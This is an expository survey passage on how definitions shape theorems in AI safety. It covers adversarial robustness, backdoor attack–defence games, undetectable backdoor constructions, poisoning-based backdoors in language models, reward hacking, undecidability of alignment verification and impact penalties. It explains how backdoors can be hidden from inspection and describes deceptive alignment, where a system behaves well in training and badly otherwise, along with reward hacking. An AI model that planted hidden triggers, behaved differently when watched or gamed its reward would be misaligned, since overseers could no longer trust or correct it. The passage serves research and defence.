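A stricter definition, used in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), counts x′ as a success only if the classifier mislabels it and it has the same true label as x. On the parity task, this definition gives the perfect classifier a risk of 0 and the constant one a risk of 1/2, because a mistake on the original string counts as an attack that needed no change. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that the usual wording doesn't make clear whether x is the adversarial version of its neighbour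 when a classifier mislabels x but not the neighbour.

### Robust under two definitions, fragile under the third

The definitions can also give different results for a classifier that is almost always right. Suppose the inputs are random 100-bit strings, and the true label is 1 exactly when 20 particular bits are all 1, which happens for about one string in a million. A standard learning algorithm called FIND-S starts by guessing that the label is 1 only when all 100 bits are 1, and drops a bit from this requirement when it sees an example with the label 1 and a 0 in that position. With only a few thousand examples, it will probably never see one with the label 1, so it keeps all 100 bits. The resulting classifier is wrong about one time in a million.

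To change the classifier's answer, an attacker usually has to turn every 0 in the string into a 1, which takes about 50 flips on average. The corrupted-instance definition also gives about 50. Under the error-region definition, the attacker only has to set the 20 relevant bits to 1, which takes about 10 flips on average and makes the true label 1 while the classifier still answers 0. Diochnos and colleagues proved that, for rules of this kind, robustness under the first two definitions grows with the length of the classifier's list, while robustness under the error-region definition grows with the shorter of the classifier's list and the true one.

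They also proved a limit that applies to every classifier and every task whose inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs and n is large, an attacker who can flip about 1.17√n bits can raise its error-region risk to 50%. Twice as many flips raise it to 99%. For n = 10,000, the attacker needs about 117 flips (1.2% of the bits) to reach 50% and 234 to reach 99%.

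The number 1.17 comes from the case where mistakes are hardest for an attacker to reach, with all of them packed together, for example on the strings with the fewest ones. A random string of 10,000 bits has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The 1% with the fewest ones have about 4,884 or fewer. Half of all strings have at most 5,000 ones, so 116 flips are enough to get from any of those to a mistake.

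This theorem holds only if the classifier already makes some mistakes, because a perfect classifier has an error-region risk of 0 however many bits the attacker can flip. The theorem also depends on the distribution of inputs, and Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover images or voices.

### Which definition allows learning

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, asked whether an algorithm can learn a robust classifier from a reasonable number of labelled examples. They favoured the error-region definition because the true labelling then has no risk. But under this definition, if the algorithm has to succeed for every possible distribution of inputs, an attacker who can flip a single bit makes learning impossible for every non-trivial class of functions. (A trivial class has at most two functions, which disagree on every input.)

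A case with two candidate rules shows the idea of the proof. The true label is either the first bit or the second bit, and in the data these two bits are always equal. A learner can't tell from any number of examples which rule is true, but both rules give the correct label on unaltered inputs. If an attacker flips one of the bits, the rules disagree, so any answer is wrong under one of them. If both rules are equally likely to be true, the expected risk is therefore at least 1/2.

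The corrupted-instance definition seems to reverse this result. The theorem uses the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is, defined as the size of the largest set of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of labels. For example, the class of rules "answer 1 if the number is at least t, and 0 otherwise", with one rule for each t, has VC dimension 1. These rules can give a single number either label, but they can never give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger.

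*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) proves that an algorithm can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension. "Improperly" means that the algorithm may need to output a function from outside the class. The paper constructs a class of VC dimension at most 1 for which no algorithm that outputs only functions from the class succeeds. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) notes that the number of examples required is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension.

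However, the two theorems also define success differently. The negative one requires a risk close to zero, while the positive one requires a risk close to the lowest that any function in the class achieves. In the example with two equal bits, both rules have a corrupted-instance risk of 1, because flipping the relevant bit changes their answer. An algorithm that learns this pair of rules therefore meets the positive theorem's definition whatever it outputs.

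If no change the attacker can make alters the true label, the true labelling has zero risk under both definitions, and the positive theorem applies to both (though it may need more examples than Gourdeau and colleagues allow). So the contrast depends on distributions where a small change can alter the true label. Researchers can also change the benchmark. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) studies "tolerant" learning, which compares the algorithm with the best function in the class when that function faces a stronger attacker than the algorithm does.

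Restricting the distribution restores some guarantees under the error-region definition. Gourdeau and colleagues studied rules of the form "these bits must all be 1" on uniformly random strings of n bits. An algorithm can learn these rules robustly and efficiently if and only if the number of bits the attacker can flip grows no faster than log n.

Giving the learner more information can also help. In Pascale Gourdeau's thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), the algorithm can query whether its current classifier is correct everywhere within some distance of an example, and it receives a counterexample if not. Learning these rules for every distribution is still impossible when that distance is shorter than the attacker's reach, but when the two distances are equal, a wide variety of classes can be learned for every distribution.

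One of the 2019 theorems, which holds under both definitions, shows that robust learning can be computationally hard even when ordinary learning is easy. The proof modifies a hard learning problem by repeating each input bit 2k + 1 times and adding the true label as a final bit. An ordinary algorithm can read the label from the last bit, but an attacker who can flip k bits can change that bit, so a robust algorithm has to solve the original problem. The two definitions coincide here because the attacker can't change the majority of any group of 2k + 1 copies, so the true label never changes.

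### Why the disagreement persists

The error-region definition gives the most sensible answers on parity, but it is hard to apply because checking it requires the true label of every altered input. A dataset contains only the labels of the originals. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) used the corrupted-instance definition and noted that error-region risk is typically not measurable. In *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, Liu (2026) also prefers the corrupted-instance definition for convenience, and warns that confusing the definitions has led to claims that only appear to contradict each other.

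*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) found no universally accepted definition of adversarial risk, but identified conditions under which several formal definitions are equivalent. Recent theorems still guarantee stability instead of correctness. For example, *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) proves that certain classifiers are constant throughout a ball around each input, apart from some exceptional inputs and thresholds. A classifier that always outputs 0 has this property everywhere, so such a theorem is only useful alongside a separate bound on errors on unperturbed inputs.

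Wang and colleagues changed another clause, replacing the worst x′ within reach with a random one. Their example is a network that diagnoses disease from medical images, where the noise comes from imperfect equipment. Suppose noise never causes network A to misdiagnose 80% of scans, but causes an error half the time on the other 20%. Network B makes an error 5% of the time on every scan. The worst-case risk is 20% for A and 100% for B, but under random noise A makes errors 10% of the time and B only 5%. Which network is better therefore depends on whether an attacker chooses the noise.

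### A game with a secret trigger

A backdoor is a change that an attacker makes to a model so that it misbehaves on a secret trigger. Adversarial inputs instead exploit mistakes that a model already makes. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines defense against backdoors using a game between an attacker and a defender, much like the games that define secure encryption. Both players know a class of functions that label n-bit strings with 0 or 1.

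1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the full description of the function and see its labels on random examples, and has to say which pair it is.

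The class is defendable with a given confidence if one strategy wins at least that often against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time.

The order of the first three steps is essential. The class of functions that output 1 on exactly one string and 0 on all others has VC dimension 1, because it can give any one string either label but can't give two strings the label 1. Let n be 10, and let all 1,024 strings be equally likely.

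In the actual game, the attacker has to choose f first, so f's special string is almost never the trigger. The original function then outputs 0 on the trigger, so the backdoored function must output 1 there, making the trigger its own special string. The defender only has to check whether the function outputs 1 on the given input. This check fails only when a random draw hits f's special string, so the defender wins with probability 1,023/1,024.

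Now suppose the attacker may choose f after seeing the trigger. The attacker picks the f whose special string is the trigger, and an f* whose special string is random. The two functions disagree on only two strings, so the backdoor is valid for any ε of at least 2/1,024. Either pair the defender might receive consists of a function with a random special string and an unrelated random input. (Christiano and colleagues add a small adjustment for the case where the two strings coincide.) So no strategy can win more than half the time, even with unlimited computing power.

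In effect, the attacker has removed a backdoor instead of inserting one. The same strategy works if the attacker chooses the trigger, because the attacker can pick one at random before choosing f. Requiring f to be fixed before the trigger breaks the symmetry between the original and the backdoored function. Without that requirement, even this very simple class has no useful defence.

When the moves are in the right order, the VC dimension determines how well a defender with unlimited computing power can do. Christiano and colleagues proved that, for a class of large VC dimension d, the best achievable confidence is max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)), where Θ means "up to a constant factor". As the inputs get longer, this confidence approaches 1 if and only if ε shrinks faster than 1/d.

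The winning strategy trains substitutes for the suspect function:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the function received. The original and backdoored functions disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs, so at least four in five of these samples contain no tampered label.
2. Use a learning algorithm to predict the label of the given input from this sample.
3. Repeat with fresh samples and take a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function's own label, report a backdoor.

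The proof bounds the defender's chance of losing by about 15dε, where ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor changes. If d is 10 and the backdoor changes one input in 100,000, the defender wins at least 99.8% of the time. If the backdoor changes one in 100, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

The limit on the other side comes from the flexibility of the class, which the VC dimension measures. Suppose the attacker uses only d inputs, chosen so that the class can give them any combination of labels. If ε is at least 1/d, the attacker can change only the trigger's label, and the resulting function looks as normal as any other in the class.

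### Defenders with limited computing time

The learning algorithm in that strategy takes exponential time. If defenders must finish in polynomial time, the usual meaning of "efficient", the VC dimension no longer determines whether they can succeed.

If an algorithm can efficiently learn a class from examples, whatever their distribution, the same voting strategy gives an efficient defence. But a class can have an efficient defence without being efficiently learnable, at least if its functions may consult a shared source of random answers called a random oracle. Christiano and colleagues constructed such a class from functions that differ from one another on about half of all inputs. No efficient algorithm can learn the class, but defending it is trivial because no backdoored function in it is close enough to the original for the attacker to use. They also extended the example so that a valid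 backdoor always exists and the defender can still detect it.

Decision trees are a more natural case. A decision tree tests one bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. If the inputs are uniformly random, a defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the given input reaches.

To see why, suppose that a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and that the backdoor changes at most one input in 2⁴⁰. If the trigger reaches depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one, at most a + b bits determine both paths. At least one input in 2^(a+b) shares those bits, and the trees disagree on all such inputs, so a + b must be at least 40. At least one of the two leaves is therefore at depth 20 or more. A random input reaches such a deep leaf of the original tree with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. So if the given input reaches one, the defender can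 confidently report a backdoor. The check takes no longer than evaluating the tree once.

For general polynomial-size programs, modelled as Boolean circuits, efficient defence is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the proof, the original function is a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The attacker obfuscates the program, rewriting it so that if two programs behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. The backdoored version contains a "punctured" key, which works on every input except the trigger and reveals nothing about the function's value there. It also contains the opposite of the correct answer for the trigger.

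The proof uses an intermediate program that contains the punctured key and the correct answer for the trigger. This program behaves exactly like the original, so the obfuscation hides the difference between them. Puncturing then hides whether the stored answer is correct. A defender with unlimited time would still almost always win this game, because the VC dimension is polynomial in n while ε is only 2⁻ⁿ. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the definition limits the defender's running time.

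### Judging a model without an input

In the earlier paper *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the defender receives only a model and has to decide whether it contains a backdoor. The paper gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could sell applicants a service that changes a few bits of their details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier always approves the loan.

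The first construction works for any model, as long as the bank can only run it and not look inside. The company adds a check for a valid digital signature hidden in the input, and the model gives the opposite answer if one is present. Anyone with the signing key can slightly alter any input to include a signature. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original would require forging a signature, so the bank can't discover the backdoor however much it tests the model.

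The second construction is undetectable even if the bank sees the weights and the training data, but it covers only random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random features. The company runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as assumed, no efficient test can distinguish these numbers from honestly generated ones.

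This creates a difficulty for the robustness theorems above. Suppose some training algorithm produced perfectly robust classifiers and admitted such a backdoor. Then some classifier would have an adversarial version of every input, yet no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one.

Christiano and colleagues cite this work as their reason for giving the defender an input. A user who has a suspicious input has more options. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that averaging a classifier's answers over noisy copies of the input can neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. But the user must know roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are, and an attacker who knows what noise to expect can prepare a backdoor that survives it. The result on obfuscated programs also proves that having an input is not always enough.

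How the attacker installs the backdoor also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attackers who act only through the labels of the training data. If training on such data teaches a model to recognise triggers, then the training procedure is itself an efficient algorithm for learning the trigger rule from labelled examples. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and reconstruct the rule. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

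Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules of the same form, each with a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the key was a single position, but both stayed at chance level when the key was drawn so that finding the rule was a hard cryptographic problem.

Kaneko's theorem does not contradict the earlier ones. Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker controls the randomness of training, and Christiano and colleagues' attacker chooses the backdoored function directly, so neither has to teach the rule through labels. Kaneko's theorem also assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers. In practice, these might come from deliberate attacks by testers or from investigating an incident, and obtaining them may be the harder part.

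### What the theorems leave open about real networks

The bounds are difficult to apply at the scale of modern models. Kaneko points out that the usual estimate of how many examples a defender needs is very loose for a large language model because of the model's VC dimension. For a class with a VC dimension of one billion, the voting strategy's bound in the random-trigger game gives 99% confidence only if the backdoor changes fewer than about one input in 1.5 trillion. Even then, the general version of the strategy takes exponential time. The impossibility results show that some circuits can hide a backdoor, but not that ordinary training produces such circuits. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether their second construction extends to other popular training methods.

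Practical results on adversarial inputs have been discouraging even where the definition is settled. Carlini says in the talk that researchers have written about 9,000 papers on the problem, but that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, levelled off after 2020. One published defence classified 92% of ordinary images correctly. Carlini changed a single character in the paper's own attack code and reduced the defence's accuracy under attack to 5%.

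Carlini expects language models to be harder still, because nobody knows how to write down a function that equals 1 exactly when a model gives instructions for building a bomb. The choice among the three definitions also matters more for text, because altering a few pixels rarely changes what a picture shows, but adding the word "not" can reverse the correct answer to a question. A model that gave the same answer after such a reversal would be stable but wrong.

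Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well when there are signs that it is in training and badly otherwise. Their definition makes defence possible by requiring the trigger to be drawn at random after the well-behaved version is fixed, but nobody chooses a deceptive system's trigger this way. They are wary of defences based on learning, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They have more hope for "mechanistic" defences like the one for decision trees, which examine how a model arrives at its answer on the given input. Developers may also have access to the whole training process, which the game does not give the defender. For example, in the construction with obfuscated programs, a defender who had the original key could find the trigger easily.

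## Impossibility theorems that depend on a domain or a quantifier

No efficient defender can find every backdoor in arbitrary programs, but in a decision tree the defender only has to check the depth of one leaf. Other impossibility theorems in alignment also depend on which policies, programs or values they cover. Some depend on a quantifier too, for example whether one method has to work for every case, or whether a single bad case counts as failure.

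### A proxy that is safe until the agent can randomise

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train agents on a proxy, a reward function that approximates the true one. Reward hacking occurs when an agent does well by the proxy but badly by the true reward. In one boat-racing game, for example, the agent spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.

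Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A policy's return is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards discounted. A proxy reward is hackable relative to a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return.

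Suppose that an agent has three policies, A, B and C:

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 5 |
| C with probability 0.3, otherwise A | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Both rewards rank A, B and C in the same order, so no switch among these three is a hack. But if the agent may randomise, it can switch from B to the mixture in the last row. This raises the proxy return from 1 to 1.5 and lowers the true return from 1 to 0.6.

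A mixture that plays C with probability p has a true return of 2p and a proxy return of 5p, so switching to it from B is a hack when p is between 0.2 and 0.5. If the proxy return of C were 3, the range would shrink to between 1/3 and 1/2. Hacks disappear only when the proxy return of C is exactly 2, which makes the proxy the same as the true reward. Below 2, switching from some mixtures to B is a hack.

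The general argument has the same form. Suppose that a proxy is unhackable and that neither reward is trivial, where a trivial reward gives every policy the same return. Some policy is best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both. For any other policy, one mixture of the best and the worst matches its true return, and one matches its proxy return. If these mixtures differ, the one halfway between them beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, so the proxy is hackable. (B matches a 50% chance of C on true return and a 20% chance on proxy return. A 35% chance gives a true return of 0.7, which is lower than B's, and a proxy return of 1.75, which is higher.) The two mixtures must therefore always be the same, which means that the rewards rank all policies identically.

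This proof uses an agent that picks a policy at the start and sticks with it, so it has to remember its choice. An agent without memory can randomise only at each step. In a hallway, for example, tossing a coin once and walking to one end is different from tossing a coin before every step. Skalse and colleagues proved that the result still holds for agents without memory. Their theorem covers any set of policies with some "volume", which roughly means that the set contains a policy whose action probabilities can all change slightly without taking it out of the set. The theorem therefore still applies when the set is restricted to policies with near-optimal return, or to policies that are nearly deterministic.

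For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward, there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently, provided at least two policies in the set behave differently. The proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses some of its rankings. Two policies must tie before their order can reverse, and a tie does not count as hacking. The theorem covers the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment because that set is finite.

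One of the paper's examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, with a proxy that leaves out the kitchen. If the robot must either always clean a room or never clean it, this proxy is unhackable. A higher proxy return then means that the robot cleans at least one more room out of the attic and bedroom, which makes up for any loss from not cleaning the kitchen. But the proxy becomes hackable if the robot can clean a room on only some days. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten gives a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.9. Switching to cleaning only the attic, every day, raises the proxy return to 1 but lowers the true return to 1.

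A claim that a proxy is unhackable therefore means little without the set of policies it covers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves such a result for a set of two policies, the best one for the repaired reward and a reference policy. The proof requires only one comparison, and the result might no longer hold if a third policy were added.

Skalse and colleagues defend counting every pair of policies because, they argue, nobody understands training well enough to predict which policies it will pass through, but they admit that the definition is "arguably too strict". If some behaviour would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, switching from it to washing dishes counts as a hack, even though a dishwashing robot would be very unlikely to discover that behaviour. In the example with A, B and C, an agent that fully optimises the proxy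 chooses C, which is also best by the true reward.

One relaxation they suggest is to ignore small losses of true return. With a tolerance of 0.6, the proxy in the table becomes unhackable again, even when mixtures are allowed, because no switch that raises the proxy return lowers the true return by as much as 0.6.

### Measuring a proxy against a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject this definition as too restrictive because they think it allows only proxies equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. That is correct for the set of all stochastic policies (apart from trivial proxies), but not for finite sets of policies.

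Their own definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking happens when optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally.

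The correlation requirement excludes reward functions that were never sensible. For example, optimising the negative of the true reward makes things worse, but Laidlaw and colleagues would not call that hacking. The comparison with the base policy sets how bad a result has to be to count as hacking.

If the base policy chooses evenly among A, B and C, the correlation is about 0.94. Optimising the proxy leads to C, which has a true return of 2, compared with 1 for the base policy. So there is no hack, whether or not the agent can randomise.

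The new definition also makes a useful guarantee possible. Rescale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus an error with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). A new policy can exploit this error only by departing from the base policy. If χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far its visits to situations and actions depart from the base policy's, then:

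true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

For a policy that always chooses C, χ² is 2 and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.8 in the original units. The actual gain is 1. Laidlaw and colleagues turn this relationship into a training method that maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. The method achieved a higher true reward than optimising the proxy alone, both in simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and blood glucose regulation and in training a language model.

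But whether a choice counts as reward hacking depends on the base policy. Suppose we add a disastrous policy D with a true return of −10 and a proxy return of 6. If the base policy never chooses D, the correlation is still 0.94, and an agent that optimises the proxy chooses D. This counts as reward hacking, and the bound gives no protection because χ² is infinite. If the base policy instead chooses each of the four policies with equal probability, the correlation falls to about −0.57. The reward function then no longer qualifies as a proxy, so choosing D is not reward hacking, although the outcome is just as bad.

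A weak base policy also sets a low threshold. Training can raise the true return, then lose most of the improvement, and still not count as hacking if the return ends slightly above where it began. Laidlaw and colleagues accept this because they don't think mediocre results are necessarily hacking. But someone deciding when to stop training would need a stricter threshold.

### Every program, or only some

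Verification results depend on a range of programs instead of a range of policies. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) assume that designers can already express what they want through a "judge", a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. Even with this judge, no algorithm can decide for an arbitrary AI program whether all its outputs would pass.

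To see why, suppose such a verifier exists. Someone could then write a program that runs the verifier on the program's own code, produces an unacceptable output if the verdict is "aligned", and produces only acceptable outputs if the verdict is "misaligned". The verifier is wrong about this program either way. This is a case of Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute.

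The theorem rules out a single verifier that works for all programs. Reversing the order of the quantifiers lets each program have its own verifier, and the impossibility then disappears trivially. One verifier always answers "aligned" and another always answers "misaligned", so for any given program one of them is right, even if nobody knows which.

Melo and colleagues write that "the keyword here is arbitrary". They conclude that developers should build systems from components with proven properties instead of trying to verify whatever training produces, not that aligned AI is impossible. Their example is a neural network that performs a fixed amount of computation and therefore always halts. If its inputs are L bits long, a verifier can use the judge to test all 2ᴸ of them. This makes alignment decidable but not practical to check. Testing every input of only 100 bits, at a billion checks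 per second, would take about 40 trillion years.

They also describe an easier method, which runs the judge on each output and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. This guarantees acceptable outputs from any system that halts, without verifying the system, though writing the judge is still the hard part.

Halting alone does not resolve the problem, although the paper's title says it does. For any program T, we can build an AI system that receives a number n, runs T for n steps, and misbehaves exactly when T has stopped by then. This system halts on every input, but it is aligned if and only if T never stops, which no algorithm can decide for every T. The neural network is checkable because it always halts and its inputs have a fixed length.

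A developer can also lose the halting guarantee by accident. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, points out that if a program calls a language model in a loop, the resulting agent may never halt, even though the model always does. Limiting the total number of steps restores the halting guarantee, but a judge written for single outputs may still approve each step of a harmful plan.

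The strongest challenge to the impossibility result is that every real computer has finite memory, and therefore a finite number of possible states that a verifier could check given enough time. Melo and colleagues reply that the verifier would need a much larger computer, which would itself need checking by a larger one, and so on. The need for ever larger computers is a serious practical problem, but it does not show that verification is impossible in principle.

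*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) tries to restore the impossibility by widening the range again. It concedes that an algorithm can check one fixed system at one instant, but argues that no algorithm can decide alignment for all finite hardware configurations at once, or carry a check forward across every change that a general system might make to itself. However, a developer could let a system install only those changes that come with a checkable proof of safety. Because of undecidability, any reliable checker must reject some safe changes, but it need not accept any unsafe ones.

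### What people may assume about the system

A checker that sometimes refuses to answer escapes Rice's theorem. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, allow refusals and still prove an impossibility. They use three definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
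- A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem states that no system can have all three properties. In its simplest form, the proof considers a system A that always gives some answer and a program G that calls it:

1. G asks A whether G always halts. If A answers yes, G runs forever. Otherwise G stops immediately.
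2. If A answered yes, it would be wrong, so an accurate A never answers yes.
3. G therefore stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this reasoning and prove it.
4. A can't give the correct answer, so people can solve a problem that A can't.

Several changes to the definitions make no difference. The result still holds if A can use randomness. It also holds for detecting whether a program enters a harmful state, provided that A always halts and doesn't enter such states itself. Panigrahy and Sharan also replace accuracy with calibration, which only requires the probability that A answers "halts" to be within 0.25 of the true probability that the program halts. If A is calibrated in this sense and always gives an answer, counting "don't know" as an answer, then there is a program that provably halts at least 99% of the time but for which A always answers "don't know".

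The problem also remains on finite computers. For any time limit T, there is a program that won't halt within T steps, and people who trust A can easily prove this, but A must either run for almost T steps or abstain. If T is a trillion, A needs about a trillion steps to reach a conclusion that people can prove in a few lines.

The theorem requires the trust assumption. Without it, a system can work from a fixed set of axioms that prove only true statements about programs. The system picks a random length limit, searches every proof up to that length, and answers "don't know" if it finds nothing. It is always accurate, and as long as every length has some chance of being picked, it also has some chance of solving any problem that people can solve from those axioms.

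People who trust the system can prove that G halts only by using an extra axiom, that the system is accurate. If the definition of human-level reasoning fixed the axioms before anyone built the system, one system could have all three properties. The impossibility arises because people may add an assumption about the system afterwards. Panigrahy and Sharan count the result as a proof even if the assumption rests only on testing.

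They anticipate the suggestion that developers could add the missing axiom, and reply that this produces a new system, A′, which fails on a new version of G that calls A′ instead of A. They also concede that the theorem concerns the worst case, and that an accurate and trusted system might solve a vast number of useful problems.

A harder objection is that the same construction applies to people. If G consulted a perfect simulation of an accurate mathematician, the mathematician could never correctly say that G halts, but colleagues who trusted the mathematician could prove it. By this definition, the mathematician would not reason at human level. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that they aren't arguing that humans are superior, unlike J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, who used Gödel's theorem to argue that human minds can do what no machine can. Panigrahy and Sharan claim only that such problems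 exist for every accurate and trusted system. They prove this, but it is a weaker limitation than "human-level reasoning" ordinarily suggests.

### The cost of agreeing on many values

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much agents must communicate to reach alignment. In the model, N agents, some human and some AI, have M objectives. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world. The agents exchange messages until, with probability above 1 − δ, the expected scores of every two agents differ by at most ε on every objective.

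Nayebi proves that for some objectives and prior beliefs, any method of communication needs at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits. The paper concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable.

This conclusion holds only if M, the number of objectives, is enormous, because the bound grows linearly with M. With 1,000 objectives, ten agents and a tolerance of 0.001, the formula gives about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, ignoring constant factors. The bound is exponential only if the number of objectives is, for example if people need a separate objective for every state of a very complex world.

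Nayebi defends the model as a best case because its agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and receive every message intact, so real agents should find alignment harder. But the theorem covers the worst case for values. It shows that some difficult objectives and priors exist, not that human values are among them. Human values overlap, and agreeing about honesty probably makes it easier to agree about fraud. Nayebi advises choosing a small set of objectives that most people can accept, such as the five scores in the corrigibility construction.

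The number of possible states, D, enters the bounds through another clause, which lets the agents start with different priors. The distance between these priors is ν. For one class of communication methods, in which the agents first establish a common prior in a particular way and each bit has a limited effect on their beliefs, the lower bound becomes M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)). If D is a trillion and ν is 0.1, Dν is 100 billion, while log(1/ε) is about 10.

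If the agents share a prior from the start, ν is 0 and the first term vanishes. Two such agents can agree on one objective by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, regardless of the number of states (Nayebi, 2025, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*). With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages. Humans and AI systems presumably don't share a prior exactly, so dropping the common-prior assumption makes the model more realistic, but the size of the barrier then depends on how far apart their priors are.

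Nayebi also considers agents that have limited computing power and learn about each other's beliefs by drawing random samples. If two priors differ only on an event with a probability of about e⁻ᴰ, where D is the number of states, the agents need on the order of eᴰ samples to find the difference. For 50 states, that is about 5 × 10²¹ samples. Nayebi infers that reward hacking is "globally inevitable", because sampling will miss rare states in which the loss is high.

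This definition of reward hacking differs from both earlier ones because it doesn't compare the returns of two policies. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, such a small difference between priors changes the agents' initial expected scores by at most about e⁻ᴰ, far below any practical tolerance. The result matters only if people care more about rare disasters than an average score reflects, as many do. Nayebi notes that an objective can be defined to track rare events. The paper recommends directly testing the states most important for safety instead of sampling all states evenly, which the lower bound for random sampling does not rule out.

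## Experiments that vary the definition of impact

Researchers have changed one clause of an impact measure's definition at a time and retrained the agent to see how it behaves. These experiments don't involve a theorem, but they show that changing a clause can change whether the agent does what a guarantee would ensure, such as leaving an off switch alone.

### The parts of an impact penalty

An agent that earns reward only for crossing a room quickly has no reason to walk around a vase. Its designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but would then have to list everything else worth protecting. An impact measure replaces the list with one general penalty. At each step, the agent receives

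r − βd

where r is the reward for the task, d is the distance between the current state of the world and a baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose that βd is 5 for breaking either a vase or some eggs. If walking through the vase saves time worth 1, the agent goes around it. If an omelette is worth 50, the agent breaks the eggs. A ban on all irreversible changes would rule out the omelette too.

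Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated two choices within d. One is the baseline, for which they compared three options:

- Starting state: the world as it was when the agent began.
- Inaction: the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- Stepwise inaction: the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. This option comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*.

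The other choice is the deviation measure, which determines how to calculate the distance. Two of the three measures they compared use reachability. If the agent needs N steps to get from state x to state y by the best route, the reachability R(x; y) is the average of γᴺ, where γ is a discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. With γ = 1 (no discounting), any state that the agent is sure to be able to reach counts as 1, however far away it is. Let s be the current state and b the baseline state. The measures are:

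- Unreachability: 1 − R(s; b), or how hard it is to get back to the baseline.
- Relative reachability: the average of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0) over all states x, or how much harder it has become to reach states in general.
- Attainable utility: the average of |Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s)| over a set of reward functions, where Vᵢ(s) is the most reward of type i that the agent could collect from s.

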